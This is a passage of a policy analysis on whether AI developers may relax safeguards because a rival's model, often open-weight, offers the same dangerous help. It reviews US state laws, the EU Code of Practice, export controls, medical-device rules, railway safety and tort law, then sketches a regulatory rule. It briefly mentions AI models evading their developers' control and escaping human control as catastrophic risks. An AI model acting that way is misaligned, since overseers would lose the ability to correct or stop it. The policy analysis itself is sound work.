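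## How existing rules treat risks that others already create

If an open model matches Mythos, Anthropic and OpenAI will not be entirely free to decide how to respond. Three American states and the European Union have rules on dangerous AI models, and some limit how far a developer can use a rival's model to justify its own decisions. Older laws on exports, medical devices, railways and negligence address much the same argument.

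### State laws in the United States

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers who train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

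The definition excludes the risk from information that a model provides if people can already find it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data for general use. The risk from a chatbot's instructions for making a toxin therefore doesn't count if a public textbook gives the same instructions, but it does count if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. The definition of a foundation model has no minimum computing power, so the exclusion also doesn't apply when the only other source is a small open model, even one too small for the law's other duties.

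This baseline excludes general-purpose AI, as a pre-AI baseline does, but it isn't fixed in any year, because libraries and websites keep growing. It therefore matches neither of the two baselines that Alaga and Chen distinguish. The difficulty is that the new material can include AI output. Suppose a chatbot explains a step in making a weapon and somebody posts the explanation on a public forum. On a literal reading, a developer could cite the forum as another source because it isn't a foundation model, even though the information came from an AI. A narrow tool for designing proteins might also qualify, since it isn't built for general use.

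The exclusion applies only to information, so a developer cannot use it to discount the risk of a model that breaks into a power station by itself, even if every technique the model used is in a public manual. But the law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It probably doesn't cover a model that writes an exploit for a hacker who then chooses the target and runs the attack. Much of the argument over access to Mythos was about that kind of help.

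The larger limitation is that the exclusion defines which risks are catastrophic but not what a developer must do about them. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, but they set their own thresholds and choose their own safeguards. OpenAI's competitor clause therefore seems compatible with SB 53. If OpenAI used the clause, it would accept that its model is dangerous and argue that a rival's conduct justifies a weaker response.

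SB 53 makes it harder for a large developer to match a careless rival quietly. If the developer's framework has no competitor clause, it would have to amend the framework first and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed its release added no risk, without tests of the rival's model to support the claim, might have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable.

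An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as narrower than California's test. In January 2026 a bill in the New York State Senate (2026) replaced the text with one close to California's, including the wording about sources other than a foundation model. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

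Illinois's SB 315 also copies the exclusion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. If so, the usual American rule for deciding whether information from a model poses a catastrophic risk now does not take other AI models into account.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they have complied with the law, including its requirement that they follow their own frameworks. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe material deviations in a report, which the developer then publishes with redactions. If OpenAI had lowered its safeguards that year, the auditor could ask for the tests by which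 it had "rigorously confirmed" that its rival was careless. But if a company had obeyed a very permissive competitor clause, the auditor would have no violation to record.

All three laws may also fail to cover a careless rival, because a developer whose model took less than 10^26 operations to train has none of these duties, however dangerous the model is. California's legislators found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need further legislation.

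### The European Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, among other criteria. Parity with rivals therefore brings a model under the rules instead of excusing it. Providers of such models can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof.

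The Code treats security (protecting a model's weights from theft) differently from safety (measures such as filters). Commitment 6, on security, exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Williams and colleagues take this to mean that developers may compare their models with open ones when they decide on security.

The parity argument is strong here. Anyone skilled enough to steal a model's weights can download a better model for free, so we can safely assume that the open model would almost entirely substitute for the stolen one. The exemption also requires more than parity, because the developer's model must be worse than the open one. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires less, since it allows weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully different from public ones. The word "inferior" is still hard to apply to models with uneven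 skills. GLM-5.2, for instance, was close to Mythos on science questions but far behind at building exploits. To use the exemption responsibly, a developer would need an open model that was better at each dangerous task, not only on average.

The Code relaxes some requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another model. A provider normally has to let independent outside experts evaluate its model, but according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it can skip this by showing that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the Code. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the provider of such a model does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

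These exemptions apply only when a model is similar to a reference model that has gone through the Code's safety process. A rival's model that skipped the process cannot be the reference, however popular it is. The provider also needs enough information about the reference model's capabilities and protections, and under the Code it is assumed to have this for models it developed itself. In practice, the exemptions mostly help a company that releases a small variation on its own earlier model. They reduce the testing and publication required but do not permit weaker filters.

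The rules are less clear on whether a provider may use a rival's carelessness to justify weaker filters. Williams and colleagues think the AI Act leaves this ambiguous. The Code requires each provider to decide whether the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable and to add protections if they are not. On the most natural reading, a danger a rival creates does not stem from the provider's own model, so it cannot make that model's risk acceptable.

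A provider could answer that only added risk stems from its model, and that this excludes attacks that would have happened anyway. It could also cite Measure 3.1, which suggests that providers study the "capabilities of other models available on the market" when analysing a risk. Providers also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could try to include this comparison in them, though it has to justify the criteria.

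The stricter reading is more convincing. The drafters wrote an explicit exemption for security, based on open models, but none for safety, which suggests that they did not intend one there. Studying the market also has other uses, such as finding out whether attackers could combine a new model with an existing one. Still, a provider could adopt the looser reading until the European AI Office or a court rejects it.

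Future standards could remove some of this doubt by stating that anyone who defines risk as marginal should name the baseline. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares company policies with international standards for managing risk, recommends this. It also recommends that developers who rely on comparable models systematically examine how differences between the models might affect the risk.

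### Foreign availability in export control

Exporters have used the parity argument for decades. They argue that if a foreign army can buy the same machine from a Japanese or German company, an American ban costs the American company a sale and protects nobody. Part 768 of the US Export Administration Regulations gives companies a procedure for making this case about items that the government controls for national security.

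An exporter has to show that:

- the item is available in fact, which means that the country in question makes it or can get it from a source outside the United States;
- the foreign item is of comparable quality, judged by its function, technology, performance, service life and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control;
- there is enough of it to make the American control ineffective. For a hostile country, this means enough to meet its military needs.

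The Secretary of Commerce decides whether the exporter's evidence is sufficient, with input from other departments, including Defense. In 2015, after a request from an American industry association, the Commerce Department found that China could already get comparable machines for etching silicon chips from a Chinese manufacturer. But in 2022 and 2023 the government introduced new controls on advanced chipmaking equipment for China, including some etching machines.

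The quality test would suit AI well because it judges quality by the purpose of the control. A company that wanted to drop a filter on exploits would have to find a rival model that was equally good at building exploits. A similar score on a general benchmark would not be enough. The quantity test matters less for open models, which anyone can copy, than for hosted ones. If a rival had computing power for only a few thousand users, its model could not replace one that served millions.

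Even when all three tests are met, the President can keep the control in place by deciding that national security requires it. The government must then negotiate with the other suppliers' countries to try to cut off the supply. It has six months for these talks, and the President can add twelve more if they are making progress. After that, the licence requirement lapses if the item is still available.

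Under the export procedure, officials accept supply from others as part of the baseline only after they have tried and failed to change it. OpenAI's clause has no equivalent step, since it doesn't require OpenAI to first ask the careless rival to improve. Anthropic's 2024 exception came closer, because the company promised to press the US government for regulation if it used the exception.

The analogy has limits. Attackers could do a lot of damage with a hosted model that stays available during eighteen months of negotiation, while an export control at least keeps the American item out of the wrong hands during the talks. There is also nobody to negotiate with once a model's weights are public.

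### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Department of Commerce published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which applied export controls to model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, with some exceptions for trusted destinations. The rule did not cover weights that were already published or closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model.

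The controls thus exempted any closed model less capable than the best open model. Suppose three closed models had general ability scores of 60, 70 and 80, and the best open model scored 50. All three would need a licence if they met the computing threshold. If a laboratory then published an open model that scored 75, the first two would no longer need one. The laboratory could be in any country, so a Chinese company could have narrowed American controls by publishing a strong model.

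This makes sense for ordinary foreign buyers, who would have little reason to seek a closed model that was worse than a free one. But a model that is weaker overall may still be better at one dangerous task, as in the European exemption. A single comparison of overall power is quick but misses this difference. The older procedure for foreign availability catches it but requires a slow investigation.

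Companies never had to comply with the rule's main requirements. In May 2025, two days before those requirements were due to apply, the Department of Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with other countries. As a result, nobody knows how well the comparison with open models would have worked. The comparison would have affected only where companies could send model weights, so a closed model exempt from the licence requirement could still have had strict filters for its users.

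### Medical devices and the drift of comparisons

Most new medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews reach the market by comparison with an older one. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The manufacturer often doesn't need to run a clinical trial. The riskiest devices usually need premarket approval instead, which requires the manufacturer to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

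The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an earlier predicate, and so on back to devices sold before Congress created the system in 1976. Regulators had never tested many of those older devices for safety. A long chain of comparisons can therefore start from a product that nobody showed to be safe, and each new device may differ a little from the one before.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the predicates of the DePuy ASR XL, a hip implant the FDA cleared without a clinical trial, through 95 earlier devices going back more than five decades. The manufacturer recalled the implant in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. A predicate can also turn out to be dangerous after others have relied on it. Boston Scientific recalled its ProteGen sling, a surgical mesh, in 1999, but a competitor's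 mesh that had cited it as a predicate stayed on sale.

*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), by Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, is the best-known count of recalls. They examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that the FDA thought could cause serious injury or death. Of these devices, 80 (71%) had come through the 510(k) route and 21 (19%) through premarket approval. Most of the others had been exempt from review.

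Far more devices take the 510(k) route, so these figures alone don't show that comparison is the less safe method. If 99% of devices took that route and all devices were equally likely to fail, it would account for 99% of recalls. Ralph Hall, a law professor who defended the system, calculated the recall rate instead. In *Using Recall Data to Assess the 510(k) Process*, he found that more than 99.5% of the submissions he studied had not led to a recall of this most serious kind. Some recalls also come from manufacturing faults, which a stricter design review might not have caught.

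Hall's rate is reassuring about the average device, but it gives little evidence on whether long chains are worse than short ones. Recalls also happen only after somebody notices a problem, which took years with the hip implants. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that the route could not reliably establish safety and recommended replacing it. It also said it had no evidence that many of the devices on sale were unsafe. The FDA kept the route, which is quicker, cheaper, and brings small improvements to patients sooner.

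The same method would probably work worse for AI. Devices such as thermometers and surgical gloves change slowly and fail in familiar ways, whereas two AI models a few months apart can differ in abilities that nobody has tested. A device manufacturer must also show that its product is as safe as the predicate, while a company that invokes a careless rival wants to be allowed protections about as weak as the rival's. A regulator could limit the drift by requiring direct tests of each reference model, so that no developer could rely on a chain of comparisons.

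### The railway principle

European railway engineers use the French principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "globally at least as good", to keep standards from falling. It requires a new transport system to be no riskier overall than an equivalent existing one. Williams and colleagues cite a description of GAMAB in which the existing state of the art is the reference.

The word "globally" lets engineers accept a higher risk of one kind of accident if they reduce another by at least as much. Suppose an existing metro line has 4 serious injuries a year at its doors and 6 on its platforms. A new line of the same size without platform staff might have 7 on its platforms, but it would pass if better doors cut door injuries to 3.

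Applied to AI, the principle would reverse the usual parity claim. A developer would measure itself against its safest comparable rival, so a careless newcomer would not lower the requirement for anyone. A company could still replace a strict filter with thorough vetting if the overall protection was no worse. Each improvement by one developer could raise the standard for others if they could find out how it worked.

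GAMAB doesn't limit total risk, and neither does the British nuclear limit, which applies to each plant separately. GAMAB also needs an existing system that society tolerates. Railways had one after a century of accidents and improvements, but the first model able to help a novice make a virus would have no acceptable predecessor to match.

### Liability when several parties cause the same harm

The rules so far apply before a product reaches the public or while it is on sale. Tort law applies after someone is harmed, and lets injured people sue for compensation. A court normally asks whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's careless conduct. This is a test of marginal effect, so a developer might defend itself by arguing that an attacker would have got the same help elsewhere.

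Williams and colleagues warn that this may fail, and give the example of a worker employed at five companies' asbestos mines in turn. Exposure at any two of the mines is enough to cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, so at least four of the companies would have had to protect him to prevent it. None did. Each can truthfully say that he would have fallen ill even if it had protected him, because the other four would still have exposed him. All five would escape liability if courts applied the but-for test strictly, but courts in some jurisdictions hold each company liable.

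Section 27 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats each of several acts as a cause if each alone would have caused the harm at the same time. The traditional example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. The mines are slightly different, because no single exposure was sufficient. For such cases, the Institute's commentary gives the example of three people who carelessly lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff. The force of any two would have been enough, and each of the three counts as a cause of the car's fall.

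English courts reached a similar result in mesothelioma cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), doctors could not tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed the victims to recover from any employer that had materially increased the risk. Parliament later made each such employer liable for the full damages. The court made this exception because the evidence could not show which exposure caused the disease, whereas the Restatement's rule applies even when the facts are fully known.

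A victim could use section 27 most easily if an attacker had obtained sufficient help from two models and used both. Williams and colleagues suggest sexual images that several models helped to make of one person. (Whether each company is also morally responsible is the question that Parfit raised with his two shooters.)

The usual parity claim is harder to fit into the rule. Suppose an attacker uses only model A, but would have used model B if A had refused. B's developer contributed nothing to this attack, so B is only a hypothetical substitute, not a second cause. A's developer could argue that the attack would have happened anyway. The victim could reply that courts usually hold a shooter responsible for a death even if a second gunman was waiting round the corner. How a court would decide is uncertain, particularly since A's developer failed to stop the attack rather than carrying it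 out. The victim would also have to prove that the developer was careless and, in many cases, that the attacker's crime did not relieve the developer of responsibility.

Lowering an existing safeguard could weaken the developer's legal position. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that has recognised a risk and guarded against it can hardly claim later that the risk was unforeseeable. The openness that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised would strengthen a victim's case against the developer. A public statement that a company had relaxed its filters because of a rival would help the victim's lawyer show that the company knew of the danger and chose to accept it.

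A developer might also argue that it was as careful as everyone else. Courts treat an industry's custom as evidence of reasonable care, but usually not as a complete defence. In the leading American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios that could have received weather warnings, and most other tugs didn't carry radios either. Their owner still lost the case. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

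The defence is stronger in medicine. In England a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, although since 1997 courts have been able to reject an opinion that does not withstand logical analysis. Many American courts have also let professional custom set the standard for doctors. One reason is that judges feel poorly qualified to second-guess medical treatment. AI is technical too, but customs that companies adopt under commercial pressure look more like those of the tug owners, especially when the missing precaution is cheap and already available, as radios were in 1928.

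Industry custom can also count against a developer. The three state laws require large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the frameworks these developers publish will give courts a record of what the industry considers normal. If most leading companies filter requests about weapons and one stops, that company has departed from custom. A second company that then did the same could not defend itself by citing one careless rival.

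## What a regulator could do once a capability has spread

No legislature designed these laws for an authority that must approve each decision to widen access in advance. Suppose a country sets up such an authority, and a developer asks to open a restricted model to the public because a rival's model already gives everyone the same help. The authority's best answer depends mainly on whether it has any power over the rival.

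### Six ways to treat a parity claim

The simplest policy is to judge each model by its own dangers and safeguards, regardless of what rivals have released, so that no developer gains from a competitor's carelessness. This works best when the regulator oversees every important developer, because customers then can't escape the standard by switching. It works badly once the public can get an equally capable model from a source outside the regulator's control. The developer must then keep vetting customers even though attackers no longer need its model, and small hospitals that never get through the vetting go without a useful tool.

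The authority could instead accept parity as sufficient for approval. If an open-weight model matches the applicant's at every dangerous task, and attackers know about it and can run it, this policy spares honest users a pointless burden. But parity alone doesn't show that attackers would switch to the other model. Two companies could also win approval by citing each other. In the earlier example, each company seemed to add one attack a year, but together they added 17.

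As a compromise, a regulator could accept parity as evidence but keep minimum safeguards. A developer that proved parity could stop vetting every customer, but would still have to keep logs, ban abusive accounts and block the most dangerous requests. This suits the common situation in which some attackers would switch to a competitor's model and others would not. The minimum is hard to set, because setting it very low amounts to accepting parity as sufficient, and setting it very high amounts to ignoring parity.

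The authority could also reserve the right to decide whether a capability is widely available, as the US Secretary of Commerce does for foreign machines under export controls. Applicants could submit evidence, but one official finding would apply to all of them. Government testers can also get better access to closed models than competitors can. The main weakness is delay, since a finding that takes six months may describe models people no longer use. A ministry that wants its national companies to grow may also put pressure on officials. And an official notice that a particular free model builds working exploits would tell attackers which model to look for.

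A cap on total risk would limit how far small increases can add up. It works best when a few developers, all under the regulator's control, cause most of the harm and investigators can trace it to their models. It fails when someone else has already used up the allowance. If the regulator tolerates 25 attacks a year and an open-weight model has already brought the number to 30, the cap blocks every new release, including one that would help defenders more than attackers. Another problem is that a newcomer could get a share of the allowance only if an established company gave one up.

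Finally, the authority could act first against the developer that released its model without safeguards. In the example with two companies, refusing only the second company prevents one attack a year, while refusing it and ordering the first to restore its safeguards prevents about 17. This is by far the most effective policy where the authority can use it. Where it can't, a careful developer may lose customers while officials pursue a company that ignores them.

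### Whether the authority can remove the alternative

If the rival's model is closed and the authority can regulate its developer, the authority should decide the application and the rival's release together. It can let both companies open their models, or only one, or neither. Considering the application alone would leave out the last option, which prevents the most attacks. This is the only one of the three situations in which the authority can remove the alternative the applicant cites.

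If the rival keeps its model closed and is based abroad, the regulator has to persuade another government to act. The regulator could block the service at home, but that would inconvenience local customers more than foreign attackers. It also can't order the rival to give testers access, so it may have to judge the model by its public version.

Anthropic recommends in its 2026 policy that third parties decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether each case is good enough. Where governments take on this role, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. With a common standard, one country's authority could rely on tests that another's had supervised.

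Two governments could go further by each promising to reject parity claims based on the other country's models for as long as the other enforced agreed minimum safeguards. Anthropic has made similar commitments that depend on what its competitors do, but it often has to guess what they are doing, whereas governments could inspect developers. If one government stopped enforcing the minimum, the other could wait a fixed period for a response before reconsidering applications from its own developers.

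Such an agreement would be easiest to reach on dangers that both governments fear. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, explores whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse by people who work for neither state. Both have hospitals and power stations that criminals could attack. But a government whose hackers use a model with weak safeguards may not want the developer to fix them, and the other government may be unable to tell.

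If the rival's weights are public, no government can recall them. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once capable models run on local hardware, nobody can detect misuse for weapons of mass destruction or enforce safeguards against it. It concludes that a system modelled on nuclear arms verification is no longer enough. The argument is right about well-equipped groups that run their own copies, but a little too strong overall, because many people will still use open-weight models through hosting companies that can watch for abuse.

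Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. The remaining controls matter most for ordinary users, who rely on tools and altered models that others publish. A regulator could require websites that distribute models to take down versions without safeguards, and cloud companies to check who rents large amounts of computing power. These measures would be imperfect, since people who upload altered models often drop the original's restrictions on use.

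In biology, a regulator can also control physical materials. A person with perfect instructions for making a virus still needs DNA and laboratory equipment, and suppliers can screen orders for them. This kind of control is less useful against hacking, which takes little more than a computer. An open-weight biology model is therefore a weaker reason to remove filters from other models than it first appears, as long as the screening works.

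### Time to adapt

When a capability has spread beyond recall, the authority can still make it less harmful. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, distinguish measures that change which capabilities exist and who can use them from measures that reduce the damage once they have spread. Filters and vetting are of the first kind. The authors call the second kind adaptation, and compare it with preparing for a warmer climate as opposed to cutting emissions. They group adaptation measures by the point at which they interrupt an attack:

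- Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. Governments can agree to track and prosecute hackers across borders, for example.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Companies can use AI to find and fix flaws, and let fewer employees see sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds. Hospitals can install backup power, and cities can practise restarting the electricity grid.

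These effects multiply. Suppose avoidance cuts the number of attempted attacks by 20%, defence cuts the success rate by 30%, and remedies cut the damage from each success by 25%. Expected harm falls to

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 42% of its earlier level

By comparison, keeping the second developer's vetting in the hospital example prevents only one attack in 31. The percentages are invented, and real adaptation may cost far more than vetting. But they illustrate why an authority that only rules on applications could fail to achieve most of what it otherwise might.

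In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the time available for this work an adaptation buffer. This is the gap in time between frontier models and those that have spread widely, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Toner argues that a government can follow the most advanced AI by watching a few enormous computing centres, but that keeping a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid, from terrorists gets harder every year because that capability keeps getting cheaper. She compares this with a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains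 traces of uranium.

Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear weapons require a material that is hard to get, and that enforcement still took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Toner therefore rejects attempts to permanently prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading, but she supports delaying their spread because that gives people more time to prepare. Earlier warning also gives them more time, and she praises developers for testing how much their models help people make biological weapons.

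She suggests using the buffer for large projects in cybersecurity and biology, though she says she isn't an expert in either field and her list is only a sketch. For cybersecurity, the list includes training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after major attacks. For biology, it includes screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses.

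Even a few months' delay can matter. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run software that a new model can break into, and every two months half of those still at risk install a fix. About 177 hospitals are still exposed if an equally capable open-weight model appears after five months, and about 63 if it appears after eight. The estimated lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity gives some defenders enough time to protect themselves, but not a hospital that takes years to replace old equipment.

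The authority should therefore be strictest before any public model matches the applicant's, because general access would then cut short the time defenders have to prepare. Once an open-weight model matches it, refusing the application no longer keeps the capability from skilled attackers, though it may still keep it from people who can't run the open model. The authority should also find out how defenders have used their time. If most hospitals remain exposed, a short further delay might be worthwhile, provided somebody is helping them catch up.

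Adaptation can also fail. Toner warns that rapid progress may bring several new threats at once, or that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is even less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control, because people have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. They note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Coordination between countries can also fail. According to a 2024 account they cite, the British institute had not received frontier models before release, partly because coordinating with institutes in several countries was difficult.

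### Why leading developers keep an advantage

Defenders gain more from the buffer if they have better models than attackers do. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the leading developers may be able to keep supplying them. They express the performance *p* that a developer gets by spending *i* dollars on training as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

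Here *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both improve over time as chips get cheaper and researchers find better training methods. A given level of performance then costs less, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, including for the leaders, which they call the performance effect.

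Costs can fall steeply. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The paper also reports that the computing power AI chips delivered per dollar doubled roughly every two years, and that the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. If both trends applied to a $100 million model, an equally good one would cost about $2.2 million three years later. But a leader still spending $100 million would by then get a model that would originally have cost about $4.5 billion. Language models may improve at a different rate, so these figures only illustrate how the two effects work together.

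The leaders therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first. They can use their lead to build defences, for example by finding and fixing flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues expect that the lead may grow, because the largest developers raise their spending faster than others and keep some of their improvements secret.

The lead shrinks when a developer publishes a model's weights, because others can then use the model without paying to train it. It also shrinks as models approach the point where further improvement makes no practical difference. If an open-weight model can find nearly every flaw in a program, a better model has little left to find, although the leader could still run more copies and finish sooner.

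In some fields, better models may not help defenders enough. A fairly weak model might help someone design a toxic agent for which defenders could not find a cure, even with a much stronger model. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways of restricting such capabilities before they spread.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes making defensive AI a third part of American strategy, alongside export controls and ethical pledges. These systems would learn what normal activity looks like, then flag and contain anything unusual. They may need permission to act inside sensitive networks without waiting for a human, which creates its own risks. They could help a hospital notice an intruder, but it would still need money and staff to replace the equipment that let the intruder in.

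When an open-weight model catches up with a restricted one, a regulator could approve the restricted model for public release and the developer's next model for vetted defenders. Defenders would then have a better model than attackers. This depends on the developer having a better model ready, and on the vetted group including the organisations that most need help.

### A sample rule

In a hypothetical case, a developer offers only vetted customers a model that finds and exploits software flaws. Five months later, a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that seems about as good, and the developer applies for permission to make its own model generally available.

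Under the rule, the authority considers each dangerous task separately, and only it can determine whether a capability is widely available. Approval covers access to a model that the developer hosts. Publishing the weights would need a separate application, because no one could reverse the publication.

The developer files:

- the exact version it wants to open and the safeguards that would remain;
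- its own comparison of the two models at finding flaws, building exploits and attacking whole networks, with further training for the open-weight model;
- evidence about whether attackers already use the open-weight model, and which defenders the current vetting excludes;
- any financial connection with the rival, so that it cannot pay for the model it cites.

A public institute repeats the comparison with the applicant's filters switched off and chooses half the tasks itself. If it lacks the staff, it hires a laboratory with no financial interest in the applicant, a condition that Anthropic sets for reviewers of its risk reports. The testers have 30 days. Before they start, the authority decides to treat a capability as widely available only if the applicant's model is very unlikely to score more than 5 percentage points higher.

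| Task | Applicant's lead | 95% range | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 1 point | −2 to 4 | Widely available |
| Building exploits | 13 points | 9 to 17 | Not widely available |
| Attacking networks | 3 points | −5 to 11 | Not proven |

The institute also tests the models together, because an attacker could use the applicant's model to find a flaw and the open-weight model to exploit it. If the pair did much better than the open-weight model alone, the authority would refuse even the request on finding flaws. Here the pair does only slightly better. Several hosting companies offer the open-weight model cheaply, so people who can't run it themselves can still use it.

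The authority then estimates the effect of general access to the model's flaw-finding. Suppose attackers would use it in 20 attacks a year, and would carry out 70% to 95% of those anyway with the rival's model. General access then adds between 1 and 6 attacks a year. If it also lets small organisations prevent between 2 and 8, the net effect is between 7 fewer attacks and 4 more. The authority can't tell whether the expansion would help, so it opens flaw-finding to 10,000 new accounts for 90 days before deciding whether to open it to everyone else.

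Filters still stop the new users from building exploits and attacking networks. Vetted defenders keep access to the full model. The developer must keep logs, close abusive accounts and protect its weights from theft, whatever the rival does.

Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, especially for models whose abilities depend on connected tools. The authority therefore can't rely only on tests before approval. Each month the developer reports how many exploit requests it blocked, how many accounts it closed, and every confirmed attack in which its model helped. Hospitals and software companies report attacks and how long they took to fix the flaws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting of this kind because even well-designed rules can't prevent every harm. According to Tse and colleagues,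 data on abuse of a hosted model can also indicate how people misuse comparable open-weight models, where nobody can observe misuse directly.

Any of the following suspends the approval:

- An update puts the applicant's model more than 5 points ahead at finding flaws.
- Investigators trace more than three serious attacks in three months to the new accounts.
- The institute discovers that important evidence in the application was wrong.

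The developer then has 24 hours to restrict flaw-finding to vetted customers again, though attackers keep any flaws they have already found. Approval expires after six months. At renewal, the authority compares total attacks with the total in a fixed earlier year. If attacks have risen too much, it reviews every developer's approval together. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to be ready to replace the metrics their thresholds use, as well as the threshold values. For example, the authority might drop a test that every model now passes.

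The rule would work differently if the rival were a closed model. If it were in the same country, the authority would suspend the application and first order the rival's developer to add safeguards. If it were abroad, the authority would give the other government 60 days to act, then test whatever version the public could use.

The rule would cost small developers a larger share of their revenue. A $400,000 application would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $2 billion a year and 8% for one that earns $5 million. Anthropic wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and Bommasani and colleagues favour harmonising rules across jurisdictions for a similar reason. Exempting companies by size would be risky, since a small company can release a dangerous model. It would be safer to reduce costs by letting later applicants reuse the institute's results for the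 open-weight model. A developer whose model was clearly worse than that model at every dangerous task could file a short form.

The restrictions also hinder defenders. The tests and the trial take about four months, during which a volunteer who maintains free software may be unable to use the applicant's model while attackers are already using the rival's. Even after approval, security testers outside the vetted group couldn't build the exploits they sometimes need to convince a company that a flaw is serious. The authority could reduce both problems by paying for quick vetting of hospitals and volunteer maintainers from the day the restricted model appears.
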